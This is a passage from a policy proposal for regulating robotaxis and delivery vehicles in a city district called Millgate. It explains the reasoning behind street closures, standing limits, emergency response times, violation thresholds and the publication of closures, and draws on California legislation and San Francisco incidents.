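6. **Review.** The Canal Street closure ends after 12 months unless the council publishes evidence for keeping it. The city must review a company's permit within 30 days if its vehicles break the standing limits six times in a calendar month. A company may apply to serve Canal Street at night after 60,000 miles in Millgate without entering a closed place, and must keep a person in each car there for the first 20 nights.
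7. **Publication.** The city must publish each closure, permit change and review the same day.

### Why the closed list is short

The ambulance entrance and the school block are closed because a single failure there could kill someone, and the company's vehicles would pass too rarely for their record to show that they are safe. Closing them restricts service little, since together they make up about 3 per cent of Millgate's street length. Canal Street makes up 10 per cent, and it is where many people most want a ride at night, so only that closure has an end date.

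The marked bay is there because the Canal Street closure would otherwise send cars to Weaver Street. Sixty pick-ups an hour at 90 seconds each fill one and a half spaces on average. The bay has six spaces to leave room for the rush when the bars close, and it is on a street with fewer bedrooms than Weaver Street.

The fixed school hours are a backup for the beacons. If a power cut disables the beacons and also makes the school shut early, the fixed hours would still close the block, which seems a minor drawback.

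### Why the limits cover every vehicle

The limits apply to delivery vans as well as robotaxis because either one causes the same delay when it stands in front of a tram. This also removes the reward for relabelling. A company that puts a person in the driver's seat and calls its car a limousine still has to move it within two minutes. The shared allowance of 15 minutes deals with the Weaver Street problem, because the company's 90 minutes there would be six times the allowance.

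The city needs its own instruments because its ordinary records are unlikely to be enough. After the 2025 power cut, San Francisco told the state's utilities commission that its records could not fully show how the stalled cars had affected emergency response. It had to combine them with stoppage data that Waymo shared, reports from fire crews and press accounts. In Millgate, the most important camera can run off the hospital's generator during a power cut.

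### Why three minutes, and who makes the call

Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, a lobbying article from the League of California Cities, pointed out that California law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene when their cars caused an obstruction. SB 1246 will require them to dispatch a local technician immediately. The bill at first gave the technician 10 minutes to arrive. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that a fixed time ignored geography and traffic. In May 2026 a committee changed the limit to 20 minutes in at least 90 per cent of cases, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The final law leaves the number to guidelines that the DMV must adopt by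 July 2028.

The think tank's objection is reasonable for a whole state but weaker for a district that a person can walk across in 10 minutes. But a technician who arrived in 10 minutes would have shortened Millgate's 12-minute block by only two minutes. The combined rule therefore relies on the hospital guard, who is already there, to call the remote staff, who move the car. The chance that an ambulance arrives during a three-minute block is about 8 per cent.

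The guard needs training in how to get into a stuck vehicle and move it. In August 2025 a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to do this with an autonomous vehicle stuck close to a grass fire near Redwood City, California, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office.

The phone line needs testing too. During the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes on hold. California's 30-second standard came later. A city could place an unannounced test call every month. Over a year, these calls would have about a 93 per cent chance of exposing a line that fails one time in five. Single calls on quiet days are a poor test of a line that fails under load, so at least one test should consist of 30 calls at once.

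### Why vehicles park during a closure

Under California's emergency geofencing rule, a company has two minutes to pass on a closure order to its cars. A car doing 25 mph crosses Millgate in 72 seconds, so it could enter and leave the district before the company had to pass on the order. The order therefore mainly keeps new cars out. Cars already inside park instead of driving out, which avoids a queue for remote staff like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

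The clause covers public events because Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie afterwards asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Under the four-hour limit, an official must decide again to extend a closure, so it can't outlast its reason just because everyone forgot about it.

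The publication clause adds almost no burden. When the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the ban took effect on the 11th and the department announced it on the 17th, according to Paoletto. A driver who saw a Waymo car on Highway 101 between those dates had no way to know it was barred from the road.

### Why six violations

If the trigger is too sensitive, the city would spend most of the year reviewing good companies. Suppose the city accepts 100 violations of the standing limits per million miles. A company that drives 600 miles a day and is exactly at that rate would average 1.8 violations a month.

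| Trigger, violations in a month | Chance that a company at the tolerated rate sets it off | Chance at four times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 97% |
| 5 | 4% | 84% |
| 6 | 1% | 72% |

A threshold of six violations gives a false alarm about once in eight years and still catches the bad company in most months. The threshold depends on mileage, so the city would have to raise it if the fleet grew. A power cut could cause 20 violations in an evening and trigger a review, but that would be a good reason for one anyway.

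The 60,000 miles for Canal Street take 100 days. By the 3/m formula, driving that far without entering a closed place rules out a rate above about one entry a month. This is weak evidence about a street full of drunk pedestrians, so the first 20 nights there need a person in the car.

### Failures that remain

A car can still stall at the ambulance entrance. The closure makes this less likely and the guard shortens any stall, but if the remote connection is down, the guard may have to push the two-ton car.

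The company can move its pick-up point again, to a street just outside Millgate. The city can prevent most of this by applying the limits on standing and noise to all its streets and keeping only the closures local. The allowance per company also doesn't limit the total standing time on a block. If six companies each use their 15 minutes on one block, their vehicles stand in its lanes for a combined 90 minutes in an hour. The city would then have to set a total for the block and divide it among the companies.

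Software is harder to regulate because the permit lists vehicle models, and a new release can change how the same model drives overnight, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. The California DMV can ask for the software version after an incident, and Millgate's permit could require it with every violation, but either way the city finds out only after something has gone wrong. Requiring approval of every release would delay fixes as well as faulty updates, and the city has nobody qualified to review the releases.

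The district is also too small for the company to detect rare dangers. The company drives about 219,000 miles a year there, so a year without a serious crash rules out only serious-crash rates above roughly 14 per million miles.

If a California city adopted this rule, most of it would probably be void, because the state decides where robotaxis may drive and charge for rides. But the city could already carry out parts of it by arranging to send emergency closure messages, having its police file notices of noncompliance, putting a camera on the hospital wall and testing the phone line. From July 2028, its lawyers can also sue if the car stays for more than half an hour.
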